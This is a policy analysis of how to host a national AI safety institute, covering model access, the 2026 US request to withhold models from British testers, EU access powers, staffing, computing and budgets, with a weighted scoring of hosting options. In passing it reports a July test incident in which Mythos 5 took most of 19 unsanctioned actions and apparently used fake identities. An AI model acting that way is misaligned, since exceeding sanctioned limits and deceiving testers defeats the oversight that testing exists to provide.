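AISI and CAISI get unreleased models under agreements that the developers are free to abandon. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, neither legally binding. Both covered security and the use of AI in public services, and OpenAI's also covered investment in infrastructure. DSIT handled all these subjects, so it had something to offer the companies in return for their cooperation. But it also had more to lose if it complained that a company was sharing too little.

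The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives testers a connection to it, which they use to send tasks and record the answers. Testers don't normally receive the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they can't copy the model or study its inner workings in much detail. They may also get an unfinished version. If the company keeps training the model during the tests, the public will get a slightly different one, and the testers will need to test again to see whether a weakness remains.

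Testers also need a version with weaker safeguards. A released model normally refuses to help with a cyber attack, and a separate program called a classifier may block the request before the model answers. Testers who see only refusals learn how good the safeguards are, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in the tests that went wrong in July. A developer that allows this trusts the institute to contain the model, and the July incident gave developers a fair reason to question an institute more closely before agreeing.

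Time is often the scarcest resource. A cyber test may take days, but a study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work can take months, because people have to carry out the work. Even the 30 days that the American framework allows under Executive Order 14409 would be too short for such a study.

The developer can refuse to share the model at all, offer only the version that customers will get, or withhold the model's written reasoning. The institute's main response is to tell the public that it did not test the model, or had too little time to test it properly. AISI rarely does this because its minister prefers not to say which models it is testing.

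Developers still have good reasons to cooperate. They get free work from experts who find faults that their own staff missed, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product. DSIT said in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI earned most of this access through the quality of its staff, and it kept its reputation when it changed departments.

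### The withheld models of autumn 2026

Before the dispute over AISI, the American government had already begun to control who could use the strongest models. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the companies had previously made this choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House said taking part in the new system was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

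Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). All of the partners were American. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI when releasing a model. Two days after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested.

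The Financial Times was the first to report, the following week, that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic did not explain why it had left out AISI or link the decision to AISI's findings in July.

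American pressure is the more likely explanation, though the timing could suggest retaliation. On 4 August AISI had published its report on the July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and an OpenAI model for the other two. But Anthropic had mentioned the US government from the start, and in October it published its own critical analysis of the same incident.

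British officials reacted quietly. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with industry partners, including Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", according to Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026). Others in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

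On 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

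The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

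It is unclear how strictly the companies followed this policy. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, though the Americans may have seen that model first. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the reports to mean that AISI would not get the models of 22 September either. AISI could presumably still use them as an ordinary customer, but with the safeguards on and too late to affect the release. The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay until release day would prevent pre-release testing just as a refusal would.

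On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the reversal.

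The White House dropped the request 17 days after it became public. By then, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, counting from the model's launch. It is unclear whether Anthropic then gave AISI the model, since the White House had only stopped asking companies to wait.

Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that the minister credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

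### Whether another host would have kept the models

A different host would probably not have prevented the interruption. The White House made its request because the developers were American, and it would have had the same reason to do so if the institute were in DSIT, a university or a statutory body. A British law protecting AISI from its own ministers would not have helped either.

Being at the centre of government may have helped AISI recover its access. The dispute was between governments, so a minister had to settle it, and Narayan attends cabinet. The director of an independent body would have had to ask a minister for help and might have waited longer for it. But Narayan was already AI minister when AISI was in DSIT, and could have lobbied the same people from there.

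The effect of the lobbying is also unclear. On 9 October, two days before the reported reversal, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration may have been growing more interested in safety for its own reasons, and British testers were useful to it because AISI had found faults in American models that CAISI apparently had not.

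American testers had priority access to these models because their government had more influence over the companies. CAISI's location in a standards agency mattered little. The request came from the office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was also one of two White House officials reportedly about to oversee senior CAISI staff.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri sensibly conclude from the episode that AISI should do more work that needs no developer's permission. They suggest that it help private testing companies become trusted providers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. Much of this would be useful even if AISI lost early access. The work would also involve AISI in building up a British industry, so it might end up judging the methods of companies it had helped to establish.

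### What European law can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a legal right to access models, whereas AISI has to request access. The Commission's AI Office can first require a developer to supply documents and information. It can then carry out its own evaluation of the model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.

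To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

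The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a developer or forced one to open a model in the first four months. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use its powers, because the Act encourages it to talk to the company first, and such talks are usually private. The powers can also influence developers without being used, because a developer negotiating with the AI Office knows that refusing could lead to a formal demand. Developers can break off talks with AISI without that risk.

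But the law might not have given Europe access to Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic had supplied this one only to American organisations. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or when they know it will, so the AI Office may hear about a model before its release, but it would not necessarily be able to test it. A company facing a European demand that conflicts with an American request could also keep its model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market.

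The Commission would keep these powers if it moved the AI Office to another of its departments, though the Office's dual mandate may affect how readily officials use them.

### Staff

People who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has drawn top technical talent into government despite paying less. It has done this partly by paying more than normal civil service rates. Its advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered the most senior researchers a package of about £145,000, roughly half of it an allowance for technical skills on top of the normal salary for their rank.

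The host department has to argue for such exemptions, but the Treasury and the Cabinet Office control the pay rules and can refuse. A more independent body is not automatically exempt. ARIA paid its first chief executive well over twice the prime minister's salary, but it needed the government's agreement to do so. If the Treasury agrees, a minister can secure much the same pay for an institute inside a department.

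Hiring quickly is also difficult, because British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, allows exceptions for secondments and for some temporary jobs, usually of up to two years. These suit researchers who want a short spell in government, but the institute then has to replace them just as they become useful. The European Commission has a similar problem, because it hired many of its AI specialists on contracts normally limited to six years.

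US federal salaries for most specialists are capped at just under $200,000. NIST's own system of broad pay bands lets it raise good employees' pay faster than many agencies can, but it needs special authority to exceed the federal ceiling. The bill to establish CAISI in law therefore includes special pay for up to 15 experts. Being part of NIST probably helps CAISI more with recruitment than with pay, since a researcher who wouldn't apply to a trade ministry might want to work at a famous measurement laboratory.

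Security clearance also limits whom an institute can hire. The more sensitive British jobs usually require several years of residence, and American clearances normally require citizenship. Many of the best AI researchers are recent immigrants. A security agency could clear staff most easily but would exclude more of these researchers, while a university could easily hire them but would have to keep them away from some of the tests. An institute can reduce the problem by requiring clearance only for teams that need it.

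Pay and clearance also don't help if staff burn out. Koopman relays a report that several AISI staff had been signed off work with stress and had received counselling as AI progress sped up. By October 2026 AISI had lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and Jade Leung had stepped back as chief technology officer. There is no evidence that the change of department caused either departure. But a small institute can lose much of its experience when a few people leave, and a new host can't replace them quickly, however much it values the work.

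### Computing

An institute needs relatively little computing power to test a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The institute needs computers to run the simulated networks that AI agents attack and to analyse the results. It needs much more computing power to test open models, whose weights anyone can download, because it has to run these itself. Research that involves training or altering a model also needs much more. A shortage of computers therefore limits this research and the testing of open models first.

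AISI used to advertise priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, including the AI Research Resource's supercomputers and a much larger machine planned for Edinburgh. The new Labour government shelved the Edinburgh machine in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Until the machine was built, priority access to it gave AISI no computing power, even though AISI was part of DSIT, the department responsible for the project.

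The AI Research Resource was a more dependable asset. Its largest computer, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. AISI could expect high priority for access while DSIT owned the programme, but the business department now runs it. If AISI and a university group both need the machine in the week before a model's release, someone in that department will have to choose between them.

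Computing is therefore the resource a host can affect most directly, but owning the machines isn't essential. A written allocation, with guaranteed priority for urgent tests, would serve an institute almost as well. Money to rent commercial cloud computing is a reasonable substitute, although renting is expensive and the largest cloud companies also build or fund frontier models.

### Classified knowledge

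A tester needs to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a model's advice on making one is correct. Defence laboratories have this knowledge, and intelligence agencies know which methods real attackers use. An institute can write harmless substitute questions, but it needs these experts to confirm that the questions measure the right skill. Once the experts have confirmed this, the results may become secret, and the institute could then publish less.

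AISI formed its links with defence and intelligence bodies while it belonged to a science department. The move to the Cabinet Office put it alongside the national security staff who serve the prime minister, which should make it easier to arrange briefings and use secure rooms. But the agencies that own the information still decide what AISI sees, and they will probably care more about its clearances and its record of keeping secrets than about which department it belongs to.

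The American institute took a similar route in November 2024, when it set up a taskforce called TRAINS with the departments of Defense and Energy, the NSA and several national laboratories to test AI for national security risks. The institute itself sits in a standards agency with no secret programmes of comparable size. But the other agencies remained free to work without it. Anthropic had already begun sharing models with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, so that its experts could test them in a classified setting.

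An institute also has to protect the secrets it receives from developers. Butcher reports a warning from Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. An institute that held model weights would become another target, and developers would have good reason to refuse to share them unless its security was better than theirs. A defence ministry or intelligence agency could provide secure buildings and networks more easily than an industry department could. For most tests, though, leaving the model on the developer's servers is simpler and safer.

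### Money and headcount

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, as the latest published figures show.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million, and over £15 million for research grants | More than 100 technical staff | June 2026, AISI |
| CAISI | About $15 million, including a loan | Less than a third of AISI's total | July 2026, Transformer |

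AISI's £66 million is more than five times CAISI's budget at recent exchange rates, and the gap in regular funding is even larger. Staff numbers are harder to compare, but AISI probably has about 200 people, the size Japan hopes to match. If so, CAISI has at most about 65 people to cover a much larger AI industry.

The size of the host's budget doesn't explain the difference. For 2026–27, DSIT asked Parliament for about £0.9 billion for day-to-day costs and £15.2 billion for capital, which in British government accounts includes research. AISI's £66 million is about 0.4 per cent of the total. NIST spends more than a billion dollars a year, and CAISI's appropriation is less than 1 per cent of that. Either host could have given its institute several times as much without much effect on its other work, if ministers or Congress had wanted it to.

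A host's priorities matter more than its size. In November 2025 DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI, over seven times AISI's annual budget. A minister can increase the budget for testing and still favour promoting the industry. The two sums are hard to compare, though, because the unit will presumably spend its money over several years, and investing in companies costs more than employing two hundred people.

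AISI's £66 million budget was easy to overlook among DSIT's billions, which gave it some protection when officials were looking for savings. It will stand out in the Cabinet Office, which has a much smaller research budget. This could help AISI if the prime minister wants to show that the government takes AI risks seriously, but it could also make the institute a tempting cut later. A separate budget line over several years would protect AISI better than the goodwill of either department. A later government could still cut the funding, but the cut would be visible to Parliament.

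An institute can also receive money faster than it can use it, as happened in Japan. J-AISI's supplementary budget was probably more than half of AISI's annual funding, but it still had only about thirty staff in April 2026. It might have grown faster with a smaller grant that was certain to continue.

### How much the choice of host decides

The host has the most influence over resources its own government already controls: the budget, computing time and permission to hire on special terms. A finance ministry or legislature can overrule even these decisions. A government that can't choose the ideal host can make up for most of the difference by putting the pay exemptions and computing allocation in writing, with the finance ministry's agreement.

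Access to models depends much less on the host. Developers normally share models with an institute because of its reputation, and a legal power helps when a developer is reluctant but still wants to sell in that country. Neither is certain to work if the developer's own government objects, as the United States did in September 2026. Moving an institute closer to the prime minister may help it overcome such an objection, but a foreign government will still have the final say over models that have never left its territory.

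## A worked choice for a mid-sized country

Of the bodies compared below, only the European Commission's AI Office had a legal right to test a developer's model in December 2026.

| Place | Host | Legal form | Who can instruct it | Legal right of access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office | Unit in a department | The AI minister and the prime minister | No |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Unit in an agency, with no statute of its own | NIST's director, the commerce secretary and, informally, the White House | No |
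| Japan | IPA, a public agency | Secretariat in the agency, with many partner bodies | The economy ministry and the Digital Agency, with a council led by the Cabinet Office | No |
| South Korea | A state research laboratory | Named in the AI Basic Act, but the minister chooses the host | The science ministry | No, though the ministry enforces the Act |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University centre that a government agency designated | The university, with the agency as funder and partner | No |
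| Canada | Industry department | Unit in a department | The department's ministers | No |
| Australia | Industry department | Unit in a department | The industry minister | No, but a planned law would make companies admit independent evaluators |
| France | Four existing public bodies | Coordinating body, not a legal entity | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | No |
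| India | IndiaAI Mission | Hub with university partners | The electronics and IT ministry, mostly through grants | No |
| China | No single host | Association of institutions | Each member's parent organisation | No |
| European Union | The Commission's digital department | Office in a department, with duties under the AI Act | The department's head and the technology commissioner | Yes, since August 2026 |

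The label "independent" can be misleading. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, calls the American centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but no law stopped the White House from taking over part of the centre's reporting line.

### The options and their scores

Suppose a parliamentary country with no leading AI developer wants an institute within a year. Its companies mostly adapt foreign models, and its ministers hope to attract foreign data centres. It can afford an institute like Australia's, which started with A$29.9 million, but nothing close to AISI. The government is considering a unit in the industry ministry or the prime minister's office, a statutory body, or a state research institute.

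The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are illustrative judgments based on a few cases, and a sensible official could set most of them a point higher or lower.

| Option | Access to models | Freedom from a promotional host | Speed of creation | Accountability to parliament | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Prime minister's office | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
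| Statutory body | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| State research institute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

**Access to models.** No option gets a 5, because developers and their home governments make most of the decisions about access. According to Stan, the US government stopped Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. No other country's ministry could have overruled that decision.

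The industry ministry gets a 3. AISI tested more than 30 models while at DSIT, and a minister told MPs in May 2026 that it was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. But a new institute would not have AISI's reputation, and even AISI had trouble at first. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get access to some models before release.

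The prime minister's office gets a 4 because Rishi Sunak obtained promises of early access from three developers before his taskforce had a named chair. A statutory body gets a 3. The act creating it could include a right of access like the European Commission's, but a developer would lose much less by staying out of a mid-sized country than by staying out of Europe. The research institute gets a 2 because Japan's J-AISI, which has a similar host, still could not run evaluations itself in April 2026.

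**Freedom from a promotional host.** An industry ministry scores 1 because it is a promotional host by definition. When the UK government renamed AISI in 2025, it promised in its announcement, reposted by ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, that the institute would boost public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

The prime minister's office gets a 3. France's security secretariat has no industry to promote, but Britain's Cabinet Office leads the drive to use AI in the civil service. According to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, runs the Cabinet Office's AI Taskforce, whose remit includes growth. Ilott's experience could make the taskforce more careful, but his appointment also shows how easily people move between testing AI and promoting it.

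The statutory body gets a 4 because it can take safety away from a ministry that also promotes the industry, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did for food and farming. It doesn't get a 5 because the American nuclear regulator kept some of its predecessor's attitudes even after Congress separated regulation from promotion. The research institute gets a 2 because the economy ministry that channels J-AISI's money is also pushing for a Japanese foundation model. Singapore's university centre does a little better because academics expect to publish under their own names.

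**Speed of creation.** The industry ministry gets a 5 because DSIT went from a new taskforce to an institute in seven months, according to the OECD (2026). The prime minister's office gets a 4 because it could open a unit just as quickly but would probably have to borrow another department's payroll, contracts and computers, as Sunak's taskforce did.

A statutory body gets a 1 because ARIA took almost two years from announcement to legal existence and the Food Standards Agency took more than two. The research institute gets a 4 because Singapore only had to give an existing centre a new title, though Japan's experience suggests that useful testing can start long after an institute opens.

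**Accountability to parliament.** The industry ministry gets a 4 because MPs can identify which minister is responsible. Kyle wrote to a committee chair to explain how he had changed AISI's remit. On 8 July 2026, two weeks before the government broke up DSIT, Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence in person to the Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

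The prime minister's office gets a 3. Narayan's written statement to Parliament about AISI's July incident left out much of the detail. Committees may also have trouble adjusting when an institute moves to the centre. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wrote November's report on gaps in AI safety, examines the business department, but AISI is in the Cabinet Office. In the United States, the White House and AI companies have kept many details of their new testing process confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

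The statutory body gets a 4. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows how a committee can protect a body's head from dismissal, but the 2020 exam grades showed that a minister and a statutory regulator can leave the public unsure who was in charge. The research institute gets a 2 because twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI, and an MP would struggle to know which one to question. South Korea's single supervising ministry is clearer, which keeps the score above 1.

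**Durability.** The industry ministry gets a 3. AISI lasted in DSIT through a change of governing party and three secretaries of state, but one of them rewrote its remit by letter and a later prime minister abolished the department. The prime minister's office gets a 2 because Andy Burnham replaced every Cabinet Office minister when he took over, although France's security secretariat stays in place when governments fall.

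The statutory body gets a 4, because ministers cannot dissolve ARIA for ten years but did take nutrition policy away from the Food Standards Agency without amending its act. The research institute gets a 3, because South Korea's law requires the minister to provide for an institute but seems to let the minister choose a different laboratory.

### The totals

A government in a hurry might give access 35 per cent of the weight, freedom from promotion 15, speed 30, accountability 10 and durability 10. Multiplying each score by its weight and dividing the sum by 100 gives a total out of 5.

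| Option | Calculation for a government in a hurry | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's office | (35×4 + 15×3 + 30×4 + 10×3 + 10×2) ÷ 100 | 3.55 |
| Industry ministry | (35×3 + 15×1 + 30×5 + 10×4 + 10×3) ÷ 100 | 3.40 |
| Statutory body | (35×3 + 15×4 + 30×1 + 10×4 + 10×4) ÷ 100 | 2.75 |
| State research institute | (35×2 + 15×2 + 30×4 + 10×2 + 10×3) ÷ 100 | 2.70 |

A government that wants permanence might use weights of 20, 30, 5, 15 and 30 per cent, in the same order.

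| Option | Calculation for a government that wants permanence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory body | (20×3 + 30×4 + 5×1 + 15×4 + 30×4) ÷ 100 | 3.65 |
| Prime minister's office | (20×4 + 30×3 + 5×4 + 15×3 + 30×2) ÷ 100 | 2.95 |
| Industry ministry | (20×3 + 30×1 + 5×5 + 15×4 + 30×3) ÷ 100 | 2.65 |
| State research institute | (20×2 + 30×2 + 5×4 + 15×2 + 30×3) ÷ 100 | 2.40 |

The most doubtful score is the 4 for access in the prime minister's office. Sunak's promises came during a burst of personal interest in AI, and in 2026 AISI lost early access to American models while it was in the Cabinet Office.

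If that score falls to 3, the prime minister's office drops from 3.55 to 3.20 for the government in a hurry, and the industry ministry comes first with 3.40. Since this one change reverses their order, a hurried government shouldn't choose between the two on these totals alone. It would do better to ask which host has a competent team ready to start.

The result for permanence is much firmer. With the same change, the prime minister's office falls to 2.75 and stays second. The statutory body would still come first, with 3.05, if its durability score fell from 4 to 2.

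The research institute comes last under both sets of weights, but this partly reflects J-AISI's early weakness. A country with a strong national laboratory and one clearly responsible minister could reasonably score this option higher.

In a weighted total, a missed deadline also counts as just another low score. This government wants an institute within a year, and a statutory body would probably open too late, however well it scored on the other criteria.

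### A unit first and a statute later

The obvious answer is to open a unit now and replace it with a statutory body by a fixed date. Britain did this with the Office for Budget Responsibility, which began as an interim body. South Korea did something similar, passing its AI Basic Act a month after its institute opened. The bill was presumably well advanced by then, so a country that has not started drafting one should expect to take longer.

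A reasonable deadline would be two years after the unit opens, preferably before the next election. The government should announce the date on the day it creates the unit, and publish a draft bill within six months, while the ministers who made the promise are probably still in office. The bill should deal only with the institute: its purpose, its director's term, its right to publish, its budget and the transfer of staff on their existing terms.

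The government also has to decide what happens if the date passes without an act. Closing the unit automatically would put pressure on ministers who wanted to keep it to pass one. But ministers who disliked it would only have to wait, and its best staff would probably leave before the deadline. It would be better to let the unit continue for a year at a time if parliament votes for each extension. A government with a majority would usually win that vote, but it would first have to explain to parliament, in public, why the bill is late.

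### If the statute never comes

Britain also tried this with AISI but never reached the second stage. Kyle's promised bill was to cover both AISI's independence and binding rules for developers, and Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that the bill would come in that parliamentary session. Ministers then developed doubts about the binding rules, which delayed AISI's independence as well.

Those doubts have lasted. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. Giving AISI's director a fixed term did not require the government to settle either question.

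The delay is easy to overlook because the unit keeps working. Each good report it publishes makes a law seem less urgent, and ministers get used to having a laboratory they can direct. In his Imperial College speech, Narayan praised AISI's experts and said "we won't look to law alone". He had a point, since a law is of little use without people who can test models, but hiring those people doesn't protect them from a future minister.

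In the example, a government that wanted permanence but never passed its act would be left with a unit scoring 2.65 or 2.95, instead of the planned 3.65. It should therefore choose the first host as if the unit might stay there permanently. On the permanence weights, this favours the prime minister's office, even with the lower score for access. But if that office also ran a programme to promote AI, its score for freedom from promotion might fall from 3 to 2. Its total would then be 2.45, and the industry ministry would be the better long-term host.
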